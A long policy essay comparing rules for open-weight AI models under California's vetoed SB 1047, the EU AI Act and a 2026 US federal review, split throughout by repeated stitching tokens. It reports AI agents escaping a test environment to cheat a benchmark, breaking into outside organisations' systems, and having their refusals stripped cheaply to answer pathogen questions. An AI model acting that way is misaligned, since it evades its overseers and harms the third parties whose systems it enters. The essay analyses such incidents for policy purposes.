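Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might need to act alone.

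Newsom's point about size was a good one. The state agency could have lowered the bill's threshold for training operations but not its $100 million minimum cost, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the law. GLM-5.3 later gave another reason to doubt size as a measure of danger, because its hacking ability rose sharply through post-training on an unchanged base model. But these are reasons to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too.

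Newsom's preference for rules based on use is harder to apply to open weights. A hospital or a power company can assess the setting where it uses a model, but the developer who publishes the weights does not know who will download them or why. Newsom's veto message did not mention open models, though their advocates had campaigned hard for the veto. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* thanked several of them by name, including Yann LeCun and Clément Delangue.

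In 2025 California passed SB 53, a disclosure law, after legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded.

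## What the EU AI Act requires of open-weight models

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, whether or not they publish the weights. California's governor vetoed a similar duty to assess dangerous models before release. The EU duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The European Commission, which enforces them through its AI Office, could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

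The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply only if the model is supplied as part of a commercial activity, though it can be free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. If a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, not the site. For a model built by a collaborative, the provider is usually the coordinator. The Act has no equivalent of the open-source steward, a role with lighter duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement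 on these guidelines.

### What openness excuses

Under the Act, the provider of a free and open-source model does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their products, or appoint an EU representative if it is based elsewhere. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. If the model has what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider has all the duties of a closed developer.

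The Commission reasons that a model is already highly transparent when its weights are published along with information on its architecture and use. Weights reveal little about the training data, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

Here the law accepts disclosure in place of technical documentation, but the two do not contain the same information. The documentation would have covered how the provider tested the model and what it found. Anyone can run new tests on published weights, but nobody can tell from the weights whether the provider ran its own tests or what they showed. The Commission's argument about training data seems to apply to test results as well. The omission matters little for a small, weak model, and the Act restores the documentation duty for the most capable ones.

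### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider may verify users' identities for safety, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a set number of users.

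The guidelines also allow narrow safety terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate and must not unfairly target particular groups of users. A ban on developing biological weapons would probably meet these conditions. Meta's ban on military use is a harder case, because it excluded a whole class of users, including some whose work is harmless.

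A model can fail to qualify for the exemption even if its provider doesn't sell the weights. The European Commission treats a model as monetised if commercial users have to pay while academics do not, if users must buy a support contract, or if the model is available only on the provider's own site behind a paywall or alongside paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the provider needs it strictly for security. A company can still offer optional paid services, such as a premium version of the model. A developer that first offers a model only to paying subscribers, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, could not claim the exemption until it released the weights.

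None of these conditions requires the provider to publish the training data or code. A model can therefore count as open source under the Act without meeting the stricter standard that Özcan and colleagues defend.

### When a model has systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the notification may be due before training begins. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the largest models. This power partly answers Newsom's objection that size is a poor measure of danger.

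A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the class, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The class is for models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the provider can submit test scores showing that its model is well behind them. If Inkling's training passed the threshold, Thinking Machines might have had a case, because Inkling was not among the most capable models of its time. But the company would have had to compare Inkling with the best models of any kind, and its own argument compared Inkling only with other open models. The developer of a leading open model, a few months behind the best closed models, would find it much harder to show that its model is well behind.

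The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class. The provider can cite them later, when it shows how it has reduced the risk. This rule is sensible for open-weight models, since someone could remove the safeguards soon after release.

A weakness of the definition is that the required level of capability rises as the frontier advances, so a model could leave the class without becoming less dangerous. The marginal-risk comparison has the same problem because its baseline moves, but under the Act the Commission can still designate a model because of its impact.

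### The framework and the model report

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate the risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and misuse. The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission gives the details, and its most relevant part is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

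A company that signs this chapter has to write a Safety and Security Framework, a general policy much like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework must set out criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable, divide risks into tiers, and describe the safeguards needed at each tier. It must also include an estimate of when the company will first have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company has to finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it.

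The company then applies the framework to the model before release. It identifies the risks, analyses each one using tests and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It sends the AI Office a Model Report describing the model and how the company assessed and reduced the risks. Together, the framework and the report come close to a safety case, because they contain a stated standard, evidence about a particular model, and a reasoned decision that the model meets the standard.

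This arrangement would improve on the gpt-oss review in one respect, because a signatory has to describe and justify its criteria to the AI Office. METR never learned which results would have led to a High rating for the model. The public may still not see the criteria. Each company also chooses its own, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models while both following their frameworks.

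Signing the code makes it easier for a provider to show that it complies with the Act, and may lead the Commission to reduce a fine, but it does not prove compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in another way, for example by comparing its measures with the code's, and should expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

### Duties that depend on control of the weights

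Providers of open and closed models with systemic risk have the same duties, but a provider that publishes its model's weights is much less able to fulfil some of them.

| Duty | While the provider holds the weights | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | It can test the model and the fine-tuned versions it makes | It can go on testing its own copy, but not every version others make |
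| Reduce the risks | It can filter training data, train refusals, screen requests and close accounts | It can rely only on safeguards in the weights, which users can try to remove |
| Report serious incidents | It can investigate through its own records | It depends on users, victims and researchers to tell it |
| Secure the weights | It can restrict and monitor access | It has nothing left to protect |

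For the last row, the code requires signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them. The web version of the code hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also includes an exemption for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. But each leading open release can then relieve developers of weaker closed models of their security duties. The exemption also refers to capabilities in general, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at biology.

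The code also asks signatories to keep assessing the model after release and to review their frameworks when safeguards become materially less effective. With an open model, that could happen as soon as someone posts a cheap method for removing refusals, and the review could then help only with the next model.

Most of the protection therefore has to come from the assessment before release. Samwald and colleagues want that assessment to consider other software and computing resources that people could foreseeably use with the model. A developer who publishes weights can also foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals, so an assessment that tested only the version with refusals intact would be hard to defend.

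### Who answers for a modified copy

A person who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know and cannot estimate how much computing the original used, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

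Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. A third of that is 2 × 10^25.

| Computing used by the modifier | If the original figure is known | If it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 operations | Not a provider | Provider |
| 3 × 10^25 operations | Provider | Provider |

In the middle row, whether the modifier has duties depends on whether the original developer disclosed its training compute. A start-up that adapts open models therefore has a practical reason to want their developers to disclose it. If the start-up becomes a provider, it must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks. For models without systemic risk, a modifier above the limit must document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

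Very few attackers would come near the limit. The computation used in training is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training text, so for a model of fixed size, only the amount of text matters. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 300 million tokens, and the original training used 550 billion. An attacker would have needed about 600 times as much text to reach a third of the original amount. California's limit in SB 1047 had the same weakness, and for a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two limits would have been almost identical.

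The Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee smaller ones, including the removal of refusals, and cover them in its own assessment. Someone who removes a model's safeguards for $200 has no duties as a provider unless the Commission departs from its working test. The guidelines do not cover liability law, so they leave open who must compensate a victim.

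### How much testing the Commission can demand

Worst-case fine-tuning can be expensive, and EU law limits what a regulator may demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary, and not excessive. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply these conditions to tests of AI models. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

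A test is suitable if it gives useful information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful differences between models, relate to a specific way of causing harm, and follow sound measurement practice. A test is necessary if any less burdensome test would be less informative. The burden includes money, time, computing and intrusion on the provider's business. Even a suitable and necessary test fails the last condition if its burden clearly outweighs the value of the information.

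Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

| Test | What the model has to do | Burden | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being pointed to the relevant code | Low | Failure suggests low risk, but success is only weak evidence of danger |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of tasks under conditions closer to an expert's | Higher, with several systems to set up | Which parts of an attack the model can manage |
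| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws from a larger and more varied set | Apparently the highest | A more precise and reliable estimate |

All three tests can be necessary, because each gives the most information for its level of burden. A regulator could start with the least burdensome test and require the others only if the model did well on it. GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on CyberGym, would presumably have moved on to the other tests quickly.

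An open model's failure on a cheap test of dangerous capabilities is less reassuring than a closed model's, because others may train the open model further. Further training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, but it greatly improved GLM-5.3. Testing only the unaltered model therefore cannot show a regulator how dangerous an altered copy could be. This is a good argument that fine-tuning tests are necessary for capable open models, although Mougan and colleagues do not make it.

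Whether such tests are excessive is harder to settle. Mougan and colleagues treat open-source availability as one early indicator of risk, which favours more testing. They would also weigh the burden against the provider's size and release strategy, and consider how far the provider caused its own difficulties. A small laboratory could therefore have a claim to lighter tests even when its very capable open model particularly needs heavy ones. Its size should probably count for little when the release is irreversible, since the harm would be no smaller. The last consideration also weakens a provider's complaint that it lacks time for testing if it set the deadline itself. OpenAI set such a deadline when it limited METR to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

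Mougan and colleagues concede that there is no common scale for comparing information with burden. Until one exists, the AI Office will have to use its judgement, which providers can challenge.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force a week before the Commission's new powers did. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation rolled back nothing already in force, so the duties for general-purpose models remain.

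Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including the Chinese models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats a model that its developer trains further as the same model, so an improved version of an old base model would seem to keep the 2027 deadline too.

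The Commission prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

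*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"; Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received these requests, mainly companies that had not already been talking to the AI Office. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. The copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had not published a training-data summary or joined the voluntary dialogue, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Open-source providers must also publish this summary.

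It is unclear whether the AI Office treats Chinese and European open models differently. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed to Euractiv that AI developers had been asked to detail their safety practices, but did not name the recipients of the requests (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists the French developer Mistral AI as a signatory, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

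Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) ("The EU's 'conditional need'") found no Chinese model developers among the signatories of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Their absence does not show what they have done about safety, but any that have not signed the safety chapter can expect closer questioning. Huxiu also describes European companies moving work to Chinese open models. If a Chinese developer's distribution terms clearly exclude the EU, a European company that builds the model into a product there becomes the provider. The company is then responsible for a model it did not train, possibly without access to the training data or the developer's tests.

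Some of the questions the AI Office has put to closed developers would be much harder for an open-weight developer to answer. In October, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, Virkkunen said that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It also notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. An open-weight developer could answer the questions about security and external evaluation from its own files, but it would know little about how people use the downloaded copies.

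### Whether the AI Office could stop a release

The Act does not require a provider to get approval before release. The AI Office may know about a model months in advance, because providers have to notify the Commission when they expect to pass the threshold. If the provider has signed the code, the office should also have the provider's framework within about five weeks of that notification. But the framework is a general policy, and the provider may not finish assessing the model until shortly before release. Officials could object, but the provider could release the model without waiting for their reply.

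Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The guidelines support this, since under them a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and requests for access are expected throughout. Evaluating a model before release is still different from being able to veto the release. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October Virkkunen urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. The Act already requires providers to carry out the assessment, but it lets them judge whether the model has passed.

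The AI Office also has few people to do the checking. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, although the Commission can appoint outside experts. Open weights make their work easier in one way, because testers can download and fine-tune the model without asking the provider for access, but once the weights are public, everyone else can do the same.

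The Commission's strongest power is to restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. Cornelißen reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that it could do so "in extreme cases". A structured dialogue usually comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The provider of a hosted model can obey a recall by switching off access, but the provider of an open model can only stop distributing the weights itself, and people outside the EU can go on sharing them.

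A staged release would give the AI Office its best opportunity to act before a model's weights are published. Once a company offers a hosted model in the EU, the model is on the market, and the Commission can test it and order restrictions while the company still holds the weights. Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 would have left very little time for tests, a structured dialogue and a decision. A longer hosted stage would give the AI Office a realistic chance, but the Act lets the developer decide how long that stage lasts.

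## The US federal review of 2026 and its exemption for open models

In the summer of 2026 the US government set up a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable American AI models before release. Press reports agree that the scheme leaves out open-weight models, but outsiders cannot check this because the White House has refused to publish the rules. The EU AI Act, by contrast, imposes the same duties on open and closed models with systemic risk.

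### The executive order

President Donald Trump signed the order behind the scheme, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who can use it early to protect critical infrastructure.

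The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. The law firm King & Spalding's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead counts the 30 days back from public release, which could come much later than the release to partners.

Under the order, the scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. The order does not mention open weights. It covers models based only on their hacking ability, so an open model could be covered, but a model that was dangerous only in biology could not. The exemption for open models must therefore come from the framework or from how officials apply it, and the administration could probably drop the exemption without a new order.

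Closed developers have reason to doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The ban was over by August, but industry executives thought bypassing the review would be risky, according to Ramkumar (2026) in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. A July CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), describes officials deciding which organisations could use the newest closed models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A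 White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

### The unpublished framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and went through it with technology companies three days later. Under the order, the benchmark and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework is not. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

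Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued for it on 1 September. The group complained that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

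The government's reply of 30 October lists 30 records, all withheld in full (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government now says that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Nothing public suggests that its position had changed by early December.

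Developers could train their models to pass a published test, which is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret but much less of a reason to keep a procedure for confidentiality and early access secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that people outside the process will not learn the criteria, which companies are involved, or the reasoning behind any result. METR had a similar problem when OpenAI would not reveal its thresholds for gpt-oss, but METR at least saw some of the evidence and could publish a review.

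The secrecy also gives an advantage to companies that have read the rules, because they can plan around them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that groups from both left and right want the framework published.

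In June, officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But the center published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, so the pause was either temporary or partial.

### What the exemption covers

Everything known about the exemption comes from unnamed people who described the framework to journalists. Ramkumar's sources said that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would be tested, and that open models made by US companies were exempt. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the policy would not apply to open-weight models, without limiting this to American ones. The accounts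 are compatible, because a scheme that covered only closed American models would also exclude Chinese open models.

The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarises American reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") and adds that an open model might still face review if it achieved a breakthrough in capabilities.

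It is also unclear how officials would treat a model that its developer hosts first and publishes later. The question matters for Meta, which plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. During security testing, the previous version, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1, reached the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a decision to publish should not excuse the newer model from the tests its predecessor needed. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's closed models might escape review anyway, because they might not count as state-of-the-art. But if a company's models do count, publishing their weights would apparently exempt them from review and also end the company's control over them.

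### Where companies and critics stand

The exemption followed a campaign against restrictions on Chinese open models. Some officials wanted to punish Chinese companies for alleged large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but call openness possibly one of the most important paths to AI safety. They argue that many researchers can examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards, while a closed model may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They add that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

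An incident that month supports part of this. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Openness helped the defenders, since closed models refused to investigate and Hugging Face had to use open ones. The claim about repairing faults is weaker, because a repair reaches only people who choose to switch to the new version.

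The letter's signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, which leaves little room for pre-release rules based on predicted dangers. They do not ask for an exemption from testing, and they count "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" among the benefits of openness.

Most of the signatories would profit from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and start-ups can build products on them cheaply. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they sell mostly closed models. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the framework meetings, which Nvidia staff attended. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobbying group.

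Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in the same statement that praised modular training. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones, arguing that such a ban would be unlikely to affect criminals. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation.

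Amodei disputes the letter's view that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He would settle such questions by testing models. Testing is a better basis for a rule than either side's general view of openness, although it gives little information about how fast a country can make vaccines.

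Anthropic's commercial interest is as clear as Nvidia's. It sells closed models, which cheaper open models undercut, and chip controls and limits on distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but it already tests its models and could afford them more easily than most open-weight developers.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University and has no evident commercial stake, goes further than Amodei's statement. He wants the review to cover open models and would ban those that fail. The government would enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out the computers needed to run the models.

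In October the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposed attaching a condition to the antitrust safe harbour that the leading laboratories have requested. The safe harbour would legally protect them when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Under *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a laboratory that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its closed models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute hopes this would draw developers away from Chinese models, which it says are easier to manipulate and subject to Beijing's content rules.

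Unlike the federal exemption, this plan would require someone other than the developer to approve the evidence before a release. The schedule could put pressure on the evaluators, however, because customers would expect a model by a certain date. The condition would also bind only the laboratories that wanted the protection. The institute does not sell models, but its plan would benefit laboratories, which would gain legal room to cooperate, and hosting companies, which would get a steady supply of American weights.

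### Testing a model whose safeguards can be removed

A common argument for the exemption is that testing an open model is pointless, because the tested version may refuse dangerous requests but criminals will use a copy that does not. MacCarthy rejects this argument but gives an example that shows its appeal. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered.

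MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave the safeguards out. This reply is only partly convincing, because closed developers keep some control over who fine-tunes their models.

A stronger reply is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The federal benchmark seems well suited to this because it measures hacking ability, not willingness to refuse. Such a test is more useful for an open model because its safeguards are easy to remove and the developer has no other way to limit the harm after release. Testers would also have to fine-tune the model, which would add to the cost.

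A better defence of the exemption is that open models trail closed ones by a few months. By the time an open model is released, the government may have tested an equally capable closed model, and trusted partners may have used that model to repair their systems. But the exemption matters only for open models good enough at hacking to be covered, since the threshold already excludes weaker ones. If the classified threshold is fixed, open models will reach it some months after closed ones, but if it rises with the state of the art, as Ramkumar's description suggests, most open models may never reach it, however dangerous they become.

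Early access would help defenders more with an open model that reached the threshold than with a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can keep restricting its hacking features after release. A 30-day period of government and partner access would have been about twice as long as Z.AI's delay before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

### Foreign weights and export controls

The other main argument is that a national rule cannot stop foreign weights. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. The best open models are Chinese, so a rule that bound only American developers would miss the models that most need testing.

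This is a strong argument against relying on an American ban, but it does little to justify exempting American developers, because theirs are the models the government could test before publication. An article in the online journal Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push users around the world towards Chinese models. A test of up to 30 days would burden developers much less than a shutdown, although it would still matter to American developers who are already behind.

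MacCarthy proposes dealing with foreign models by acting on the companies that host them. This would have some effect, because most people need someone else's servers to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. If American hosts dropped a model, ordinary businesses would stop using it and casual misusers would have more trouble finding it. The ban is more like copyright enforcement than gun control, which is MacCarthy's comparison, because anyone with the weights can easily copy them. Removing pirated films from large websites has made them harder to find but has not eliminated them. A well-funded attacker could use private servers or a host abroad, and hosts would also have to recognise altered copies under new names.

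Timing would also be difficult, because American testers have to wait for the public release of the weights if a foreign developer doesn't cooperate. Their results then come too late to keep the weights private, as happened with the government's assessment of GLM-5.3.

Export controls have similar limits. The directive of 12 June worked because Anthropic ran the models and could turn them off. With an open model, such an order could help only before publication. Gomes notes that even the Biden administration's broad export rule of January 2025, which covered the weights of some closed models, exempted published ones. Another article in Just Security points out that controls on open models would force developers to check who was downloading them. This would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

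Khawam argues that export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Amodei prefers to target the supply of advanced chips, which a foreign developer needs before it has weights to publish. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but accepts that firms providing access to models are often well placed to act against misuse. MacCarthy takes a fairly similar view of hosts, but would back it with a ban.

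American officials have considered tougher measures against Chinese models. Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October distillation had not led the government to put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Penalties for distillation would punish a company for how it trained its model, whether or not the model was dangerous.

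MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that the rules have to extend to China. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules, and use that requirement as leverage in negotiations. He argues that exempting open models gives up that leverage.

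### What remains for an exempt model

The official order and the press reports give the following answers to the four questions.

| Question | Covered closed model | Exempt open model |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence does the scheme produce? | Results from a classified hacking benchmark, if the developer takes part | None |
| Who checks it? | The NSA and other agencies | Nobody under the scheme, though outsiders can test the weights once they are public |
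| Who can stop the release? | Nobody under the order, though the Commerce Department has used export controls to block access | Only the developer under the scheme |
| Who answers for harm? | The order tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI for hacking and other crimes, and gives developers no liability | The same |

The review is not a full safety demonstration, even for the models it covers. The tests concern hacking, so they cannot show whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The public sees neither the results nor the standard. However, the scheme lets officials and selected defenders study a dangerous model while its developer can still restrict it.

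The exemption removes that chance, and none of the reports mentions a duty in return to publish test results, describe safeguards or notify the government before a release. The EU at least requires providers of free models to publish a summary of their training data. In the United States, any legal duty for exempt developers to disclose their safety work comes mainly from state law, chiefly in California and New York. Federal officials who want to know whether an exempt model can break into a power company's network can ask the developer for its results, but they may have to wait until the weights are public to test the model themselves.

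## Why safety demonstrations weigh on decentralised projects

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.AI could each hire testers, withhold their weights and respond to a regulator. In a decentralised project, contributors build a model together and no single owner controls the work, the computers or the release, so there may be nobody who can do these things. A duty to demonstrate safety before release could therefore prevent such a project from releasing even a harmless model. The likelihood of this depends partly on how decentralised real projects are.

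### Three projects and who ran them

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Covenant AI trained a 72.7-billion-parameter language model on computers that strangers connected over the internet. It was the largest run of its kind at the time. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could contribute without approval. In each round, contributors trained their own full copy of the model for about 20 minutes on an assigned share of the data, then uploaded a compressed summary of how it had changed. A validator on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for AI work, scored the summaries and chose up to 20 of them. Every contributor then applied the average of the chosen summaries to their own copy.

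At least 70 contributors took part. Nobody knows the exact number, because the researchers could count only network accounts, which can change hands. Covenant AI published the final model and some earlier versions under the permissive Apache licence. It reported the model's scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and included sample answers on planning a house move and why the sky is blue, but it reported no tests of dangerous capabilities.

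*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research split Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, into seven consecutive stages and gave each contributor only one, so no contributor held the whole model. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and owners connected and disconnected their machines at will. But Pluralis ran the services that admitted machines, saved copies of the model and monitored the training. The company evaluated the speed and quality of the training.

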